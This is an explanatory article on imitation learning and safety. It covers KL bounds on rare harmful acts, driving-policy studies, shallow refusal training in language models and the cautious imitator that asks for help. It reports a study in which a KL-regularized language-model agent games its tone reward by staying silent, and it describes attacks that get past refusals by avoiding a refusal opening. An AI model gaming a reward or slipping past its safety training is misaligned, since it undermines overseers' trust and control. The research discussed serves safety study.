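|---|---|---|
| Always predicts scrolling | 30% | 0% |
| Chooses actions in the true proportions | 15.5% | 5% |

The second model simulates the group perfectly, but it matches individual shoppers about half as often as the first. A shop would learn nothing from the first model about how a new page would affect sales. Conversely, an assistant told to buy the cheapest kettle could do so every time and still have a low match rate with people who were only browsing.

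A low match can also indicate a bad recording, and developers sometimes use it to filter training data. Before training, GUI-Libra used another model to predict each recorded action ten times and discarded the steps where fewer than three predictions matched. This removes many faulty labels, but it can also remove steps where people make different choices. On the shopping page, the same rule would discard about three quarters of the recorded steps, even if the model predicted each choice as often as shoppers actually made it.

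## Safety: what agreement says about rare harmful actions

Some argue that imitation is a safe design because a close enough copy of a careful person should rarely do what that person never would. For example, a copy of an accountant who never pays strangers should almost never pay them either. The argument is sound, but it requires much closer agreement than a held-out set can confirm.

### How close the copy has to be

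The relevant measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which also limits how far Allie's search can move from human play. For one step, with h(a) for the human's probability of taking action a and π(a) for the agent's,

KL = Σₐ h(a) × ln(h(a) / π(a))

Suppose accountants click on the next field 60% of the time and press Tab 40% of the time. An agent clicks on the next field 59.94% of the time, presses Tab 39.96% and cancels the payment 0.1%. It gives each human action 0.999 times the accountants' probability, so the divergence is −ln 0.999, or about 0.001.

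The divergence between whole runs, K, is the sum of these per-step values, averaged over the human's runs. The probability of a run is the product of the probabilities of its actions and of the website's responses. The website responds to the human and the agent in the same way, so the response probabilities cancel when we divide the human's probability of a run by the agent's. Taking the logarithm then turns the product of the remaining action-probability ratios into a sum.

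Let q be the probability that an agent's run contains something the human never does. The agent then has a probability of only 1 − q left for all the human's runs. K is smallest if the agent divides this remainder among them in the human's own proportions, which makes every ratio 1/(1 − q) and K equal to −ln(1 − q). Any other division makes K larger, so

q ≤ 1 − e^(−K)

| KL per step | K over 1,000 steps | Highest chance of a forbidden act |
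|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 63% |
| 0.0001 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 0.00001 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.1% |

The agent that cancels 0.1% of the time reaches the limit in the top row. The bound applies to closed-loop runs even though K comes from the human's runs, because the agent must leave the human's path before it can reach an unfamiliar situation, and q already includes every way of leaving that path.

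The rarity of an act in the human's behavior gives almost no extra protection against the agent committing it. If an accountant makes a disastrous payment once in a million runs, an agent with K = 0.001 could make one about once in a thousand runs.

### Why log loss doesn't reveal K

Log loss contains the human's own unpredictability as well as the agent's divergence:

log loss = entropy of the human's choices + average KL per step

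If every step were a 60/40 choice, the entropy would be 0.673, and an agent with a divergence of 0.001 would have a log loss of 0.674. To detect the divergence, a developer would have to know the entropy to three decimal places, which is hard to estimate that precisely because recordings usually show only one choice per situation. Even if the developer knew the exact entropy, chance variation over 10,000 held-out steps would leave the measured log loss uncertain by about ±0.004.

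A developer could treat the whole log loss as divergence and still have a valid bound, since entropy can't be negative. But over 1,000 steps K would then be 674, and the bound would allow a forbidden act in practically every run. Log loss is more useful for comparing two agents on the same recordings. The entropy is the same for both, so the difference in log loss estimates the difference in divergence. A developer can use this to tell which agent is closer to the human, but not whether either is close enough.

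### What a clean record allows

A developer could instead count harmful acts directly. If an agent commits none in n independent steps, the highest rate p that is still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

which makes p about 3/n. After 10,000 clean steps, the agent could still commit a harmful act at 0.0003 of steps, or in 26% of 1,000-step runs. Reducing that 26% to 0.1% would take about 3 million clean steps.

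Held-out steps are rarely independent. If the 10,000 steps come from ten recordings, they may repeat the same few suppliers and screens. They also come only from situations the demonstrator reached, so testing on them can't reveal failures like that of the robot arm that never started moving. Even if the steps were independent, a dangerous choice that comes up once in 10,000 steps on average would have a 37% chance of being missing from the held-out set.

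Ten closed-loop runs of 1,000 steps with no harmful act also limit the risk to 26% per run. This calculation assumes only that the runs are independent of each other, not that the steps within a run are. This guarantee is still weak, so researchers look for dangerous situations deliberately instead of waiting for them to occur.

### Driving in the hardest scenarios

Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, trained driving policies on more than 100,000 miles of recorded driving in San Francisco. They ranked ten-second test scenarios by difficulty, using a classifier that predicted whether another planner would have a collision or near miss. The table shows how often each policy collided or left the road in closed-loop simulation.

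| Training method | All scenarios | Hardest 10% | Hardest 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 4.35% | 6.72% | 9.74% |
| Imitation with practice in the simulator | 2.48% | 4.22% | 7.28% |
| Cloning plus reinforcement learning | 3.35% | 2.88% | 3.72% |

Imitation with practice had the lowest failure rate overall, but in the hardest 1% of scenarios it failed about twice as often as the policy that also learned from rewards. Those rewards only penalized the policy for getting too close to other vehicles or the edge of the road. A developer who compared only average failure rates would have chosen the policy that was worse in the hardest scenarios.

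Training on the hardest 10% of scenarios improved all three methods' results in the hardest 1%. The policy with rewards then failed in 2.59% of these scenarios, 38% less often than imitation with practice, which failed in 4.21%. However, the policy with rewards covered only 88% of the human driver's distance, compared with 97% for imitation with practice, so it may have failed less often partly because it drove less far.

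The simulation also exaggerated some failures, because other vehicles repeated their recorded movements and couldn't avoid the car. The researchers examined 40 failures of each of these two policies. In 15 failures of the policy with rewards and 6 of the other policy, another vehicle hit the car because the car was no longer where the human driver had been.

At the rates in the table, the hardest 1% of scenarios would account for only about 2% of the cloned policy's failures, so looking only there would miss most of them. The hardest scenarios matter more if crashes there are also more severe, which a count of failures doesn't measure.

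#### Teaching planners to avoid collisions

Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026), in *CriticalScenes*, added dangerous situations to the training data. They rebuilt recorded street scenes in three dimensions, put another vehicle on a collision course with the car and calculated a path that avoided the collision. They trained two planners on 100 of these scenarios, mixed with ordinary driving. They then measured how far each planner's path was from a reference path three seconds ahead. In a separate closed-loop test with 2,000 runs per model, they measured how often each planner crashed.

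| Planner | Error, dangerous scenarios | Error, ordinary recordings | Closed-loop collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SparseDrive, before | 1.97 m | 0.95 m | 52.7% |
| SparseDrive, after | 2.39 m | 1.62 m | 28.2% |
| UniAD, before | 16.77 m | 1.77 m | 66.7% |
| UniAD, after | 1.99 m | 1.73 m | 65.2% |

SparseDrive's collision rate fell by almost half, although its error rose on both sets of recordings. UniAD's error in dangerous scenarios fell by 88%, but it crashed nearly as often as before. Checking the planned paths for collisions was a better guide to the direction of change, since both planners improved on that measure, but UniAD improved more on it than SparseDrive did.

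SparseDrive's result is probably a little too favorable, because the researchers kept the version that did best in closed loop, and further training made it worse. The set of dangerous recordings also had only 20 scenarios. Neither problem is likely to explain a 24-percentage-point drop in collisions.

Imitation can improve when the demonstrations concentrate on dangerous moments. *Improving While Deployed* (2026) reports that imitating recordings of people taking over from a driving system raised success in five difficult kinds of scenario from 70.9% to 75.3%. The paper's own method, which also learned from these takeovers, reached 81.6%.

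Closer imitation can also add serious failures without clearly changing the average score. *Lao Siji* (2026) reports four changes that made a driving policy's training follow human drivers more closely, such as using the human's speed as the target. None had a clear effect on the average score, but each added between 3 and 18 scenes in which the car scored zero through its own fault.

### Safety in the first few tokens

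In language models, a few tokens can decide whether a whole reply is safe. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, partly by having them imitate refusals that people wrote. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared the same models with and without safety training by calculating the KL divergence between the two versions at each token of harmful answers to 330 requests. The divergence was much larger in the first few tokens than in later ones.

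A short opening has this much influence because text that starts as a refusal usually continues as one. In an experiment on a model with no safety training, starting its replies with a refusal phrase cut the rate of harmful replies from 69% to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. But safety training gives much less protection once a reply has begun with something other than a refusal.

Qi and colleagues trace part of the problem to the demonstrations. People who write refusals don't first write half of a harmful answer, so the model sees no examples of stopping partway. Imitation-trained driving models have the same problem when the recordings never show how to return to the lane. The researchers added examples that begin harmfully and then change to a refusal. Training then affected more of the reply, and the models were often harder to misuse.

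An average over tokens can hide this weakness almost completely. Suppose the demonstrators always answer a certain request with a 300-token refusal, and a model copies them perfectly except that it complies 10% of the time. Its log loss is −ln 0.9 divided by 300, or 0.00035 per token, but it gives a harmful answer to one request in ten. The total divergence over the whole response is 0.105, which gives the correct risk, since 1 − e^(−0.105) is 10%.

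*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) offers another explanation for the concentration. Early tokens affect every later prediction, so the paper argues that they receive a stronger training signal. Several methods now try to spread the effect:

- *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trains models in stages. Averaged over three models, its measure of how strongly training suppresses unsafe text rose from 3.3 to 9.0 between tokens 20 and 100. The models also became more resistant to attacks that bypass the opening.
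- *ShallowDefend* (2026) has the model assess the request before deciding how to answer. Most of the change from training then falls in the assessment, up to the decision.
- *SAVeR²* (2026) trains the model to reason about safety, and reports a large divergence from the original model throughout the reasoning and the answer. On general tasks, the divergence stayed very low.

A large divergence shows only that training changed the model's predictions, not that it made them safer. The evidence from staged training is stronger because it comes from measuring unsafe text specifically. The kind of token matters as well as its position. In *EOPSA* (2026), where a student model learns from a safer teacher, safety-critical kinds of token made up 29% of the candidate training tokens but accounted for 48% of the divergence. Most of the other differences were stylistic.

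A model can also refuse like a careful person and still be able to do harm, just as Maia-2 retains knowledge of good moves while it imitates beginners.

### Harm that agreement rewards

The KL bound does not protect against harm that people themselves do. An agent with K = 0 takes every action, including mistakes, exactly as often as its demonstrators do. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, call one kind of mistake an imitative falsehood, meaning a false answer that is likely in the text a model learned from.

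Suppose 60% of the people who answer a question repeat a popular myth and 40% give the true answer. Both models in the table sample their answers from their own probabilities.

| Model | Top-1 match | Log loss | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduces people's proportions | 60% | 0.67 | 40% |
| Gives the true answer 99% of the time | 40% | 2.77 | 99% |

The truthful model is worse on both agreement scores.

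Lin and colleagues wrote 817 questions that some people answer falsely because of a misconception. The best model they tested answered 58% truthfully, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Larger models were generally less truthful. In one family, the largest was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of GPT-3 answered only "You smash a mirror," and the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

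These percentages don't apply to ordinary questions. The researchers chose 437 of the questions by testing candidates on GPT-3 and dropping those it consistently answered correctly. This selection could also make the largest models look worse for reasons unrelated to imitation, such as unusual wording. But larger models did better on ordinary factual questions worded the same way, which supports the view that they had learned the misconceptions more thoroughly.

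#### Where TruthfulQA stands now

Larger models did worse than smaller ones in the benchmark's early years. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, an update from the benchmark's creators, associates this pattern with models such as GPT-3. The update also introduced a version with two answers per question, because models could sometimes answer the older multiple-choice questions correctly by looking for the odd one out. According to Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, current models come close to the human baseline on the new version.

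That version is easier to guess than it should be. Namjoo and colleagues built a simple classifier that uses only six features of the answers, including their length and the number of negative words. It picked out correct answers with 68.9% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Negative words helped most, because the truth about a myth is often that something does not happen. The researchers removed questions until the classifier's accuracy fell to 52.2%, which left 476 of 790. The shortened test ranked 14 models much as the full one did (correlation 0.92), so this flaw may inflate scores without greatly changing the models' ranking.

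Current scores also don't show that imitation now produces truthful answers, because leading models are often trained further with rewards for good answers. Lin and colleagues recommended roughly this in 2021, arguing that training on goals other than imitation was more promising than only making models larger.

### Imitators that ask for help

An imitator can avoid some harmful acts by recognizing when it doesn't know what the demonstrator would do. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed one that works as follows:

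1. It keeps a list of possible models of the demonstrator and updates the weight of each whenever it sees the demonstrator act.
2. It selects the models that still have substantial weight.
3. It gives each action the lowest probability that any selected model assigns to it.
4. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, it lets the demonstrator choose the action.

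Suppose three equally plausible models of the accountant remain.

| Model | Click | Tab | Pay a new account | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 40% | 0% | – |
| Model B | 55% | 45% | 0% | – |
| Model C | 50% | 40% | 10% | – |
| Ordinary average | 55% | 41.7% | 3.3% | – |
| Cautious imitator | 50% | 40% | 0% | 10% |

An imitator that averages the models would pay a new account 3.3% of the time. The cautious imitator never would, because two of the models rule it out. If one of those two is correct, the accountant wouldn't make the payment when asked, either.

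The guarantee depends on the correct model remaining among those selected. If w is that model's initial weight and α is the threshold for selection, the probability that it ever drops out is at most α/w. As long as it stays, the imitator takes only actions the demonstrator might take. The imitator also asks for help less often over time. Unlike most theory of imitation, this result doesn't assume that the task can restart after a disaster.

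Cohen and colleagues tested the method in a simulated travel agency, where an employee recommends restaurants to three clients. A client leaves if the recommendations clearly don't match their tastes. The imitator started with about half a million possible models of the employee. Over 20 simulations of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of 487 times per simulation, and no client left. Only about three eighths of the steps required a recommendation, so it asked for help at about 4% of those steps.

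The theory itself promises much less. With A possible actions, the limit on requests for help is

sum over all steps of (probability of asking)³ ≤ A × (24/w + 12) / α³

For the travel agency, with equal initial weights, the right-hand side is about 2 × 10^50. This rules out constant requests forever, but not for any realistic period. The guarantee for acts the demonstrator commits rarely rather than never depends on the same quantity and is equally weak in practice.

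The method also requires the correct model of the demonstrator to be on the list from the start, which is unrealistic when the demonstrator is a person. The developer has to choose α without knowing w. If α is too high, the correct model may drop out, and if it is too low, the imitator asks for help too often. A person has to remain available while the agent is working, whereas DAgger needs one only during training.

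### Optimizing while staying close to an imitator

Many developers train an imitator further with rewards and a penalty for behaving too differently from the original imitator, as in GUI-Libra. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) warn in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this penalty may not keep a capable agent behaving like the people the imitator learned from.

One reason is that small KL divergences don't add up the way distances do. Suppose a person never cancels a payment, while the imitator and the agent each cancel 0.1% of the time. The divergence between the person and the imitator, averaged over the person's actions, is about 0.001, and the divergence between the agent and the imitator is zero. But the divergence between the agent and the person, averaged over the agent's actions, is infinite, because the agent sometimes cancels a payment and the person never does.

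Optimization can then make the unwanted act much more common. If the imitator gives some behavior a probability p, an agent can adopt it every time with a total KL divergence from the imitator of ln(1/p). For a behavior with a probability of 1 in 22,000, that is about 10 nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural). Over a 256-token conversation, this averages only 0.04 nats per token.

A careful imitator can't rule out harmful actions in new situations, because it has never seen what the person would do there. Cohen and colleagues prove that there is always a policy that waits for something unprecedented and then pursues the reward almost perfectly, with only limited divergence from an idealized imitator. How far the policy must diverge depends on how simply a program can describe the new event and the goal, not directly on the amount of human data. More data leaves fewer simple events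 that have never happened, but the benefit grows extremely slowly.

The researchers tested part of the argument with Mixtral, a language model trained to predict text. The agent played a teacher in a conversation and earned rewards when the student's replies had a positive tone. Its total divergence was limited to either 10 or 20 nats per conversation. With the 20-nat limit, it learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, which counted as neutral and earned half of the maximum reward. The agent used much of the permitted divergence to establish the silence, and maintaining it afterward required little more.

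A separate language model compared the conversations and preferred the original model's to the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time. When the conversations were longer but the total allowance was the same, the average divergence per token was lower, but empty replies stayed about as frequent with 10 nats and became more frequent with 20. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring total divergence instead of the average per token.

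The experiment supports the claim that optimization can find and exploit a simple behavior that people would rarely show, while increasing divergence only slightly. It doesn't show that such agents become dangerous. Silence was a poor but harmless result, and the reward was crude. The proof also concerns an ideal form of prediction that no real system can carry out.

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary imitator with the cautious one that asks for help. If the correct model of the person remains selected, the cautious imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person would. An agent within 10 nats of this imitator is therefore also within 10 nats of the person, and can't do anything the person never does. But no one knows how to build such an imitator for a large language model, and the agent would sometimes have to stop and wait for a person to decide.
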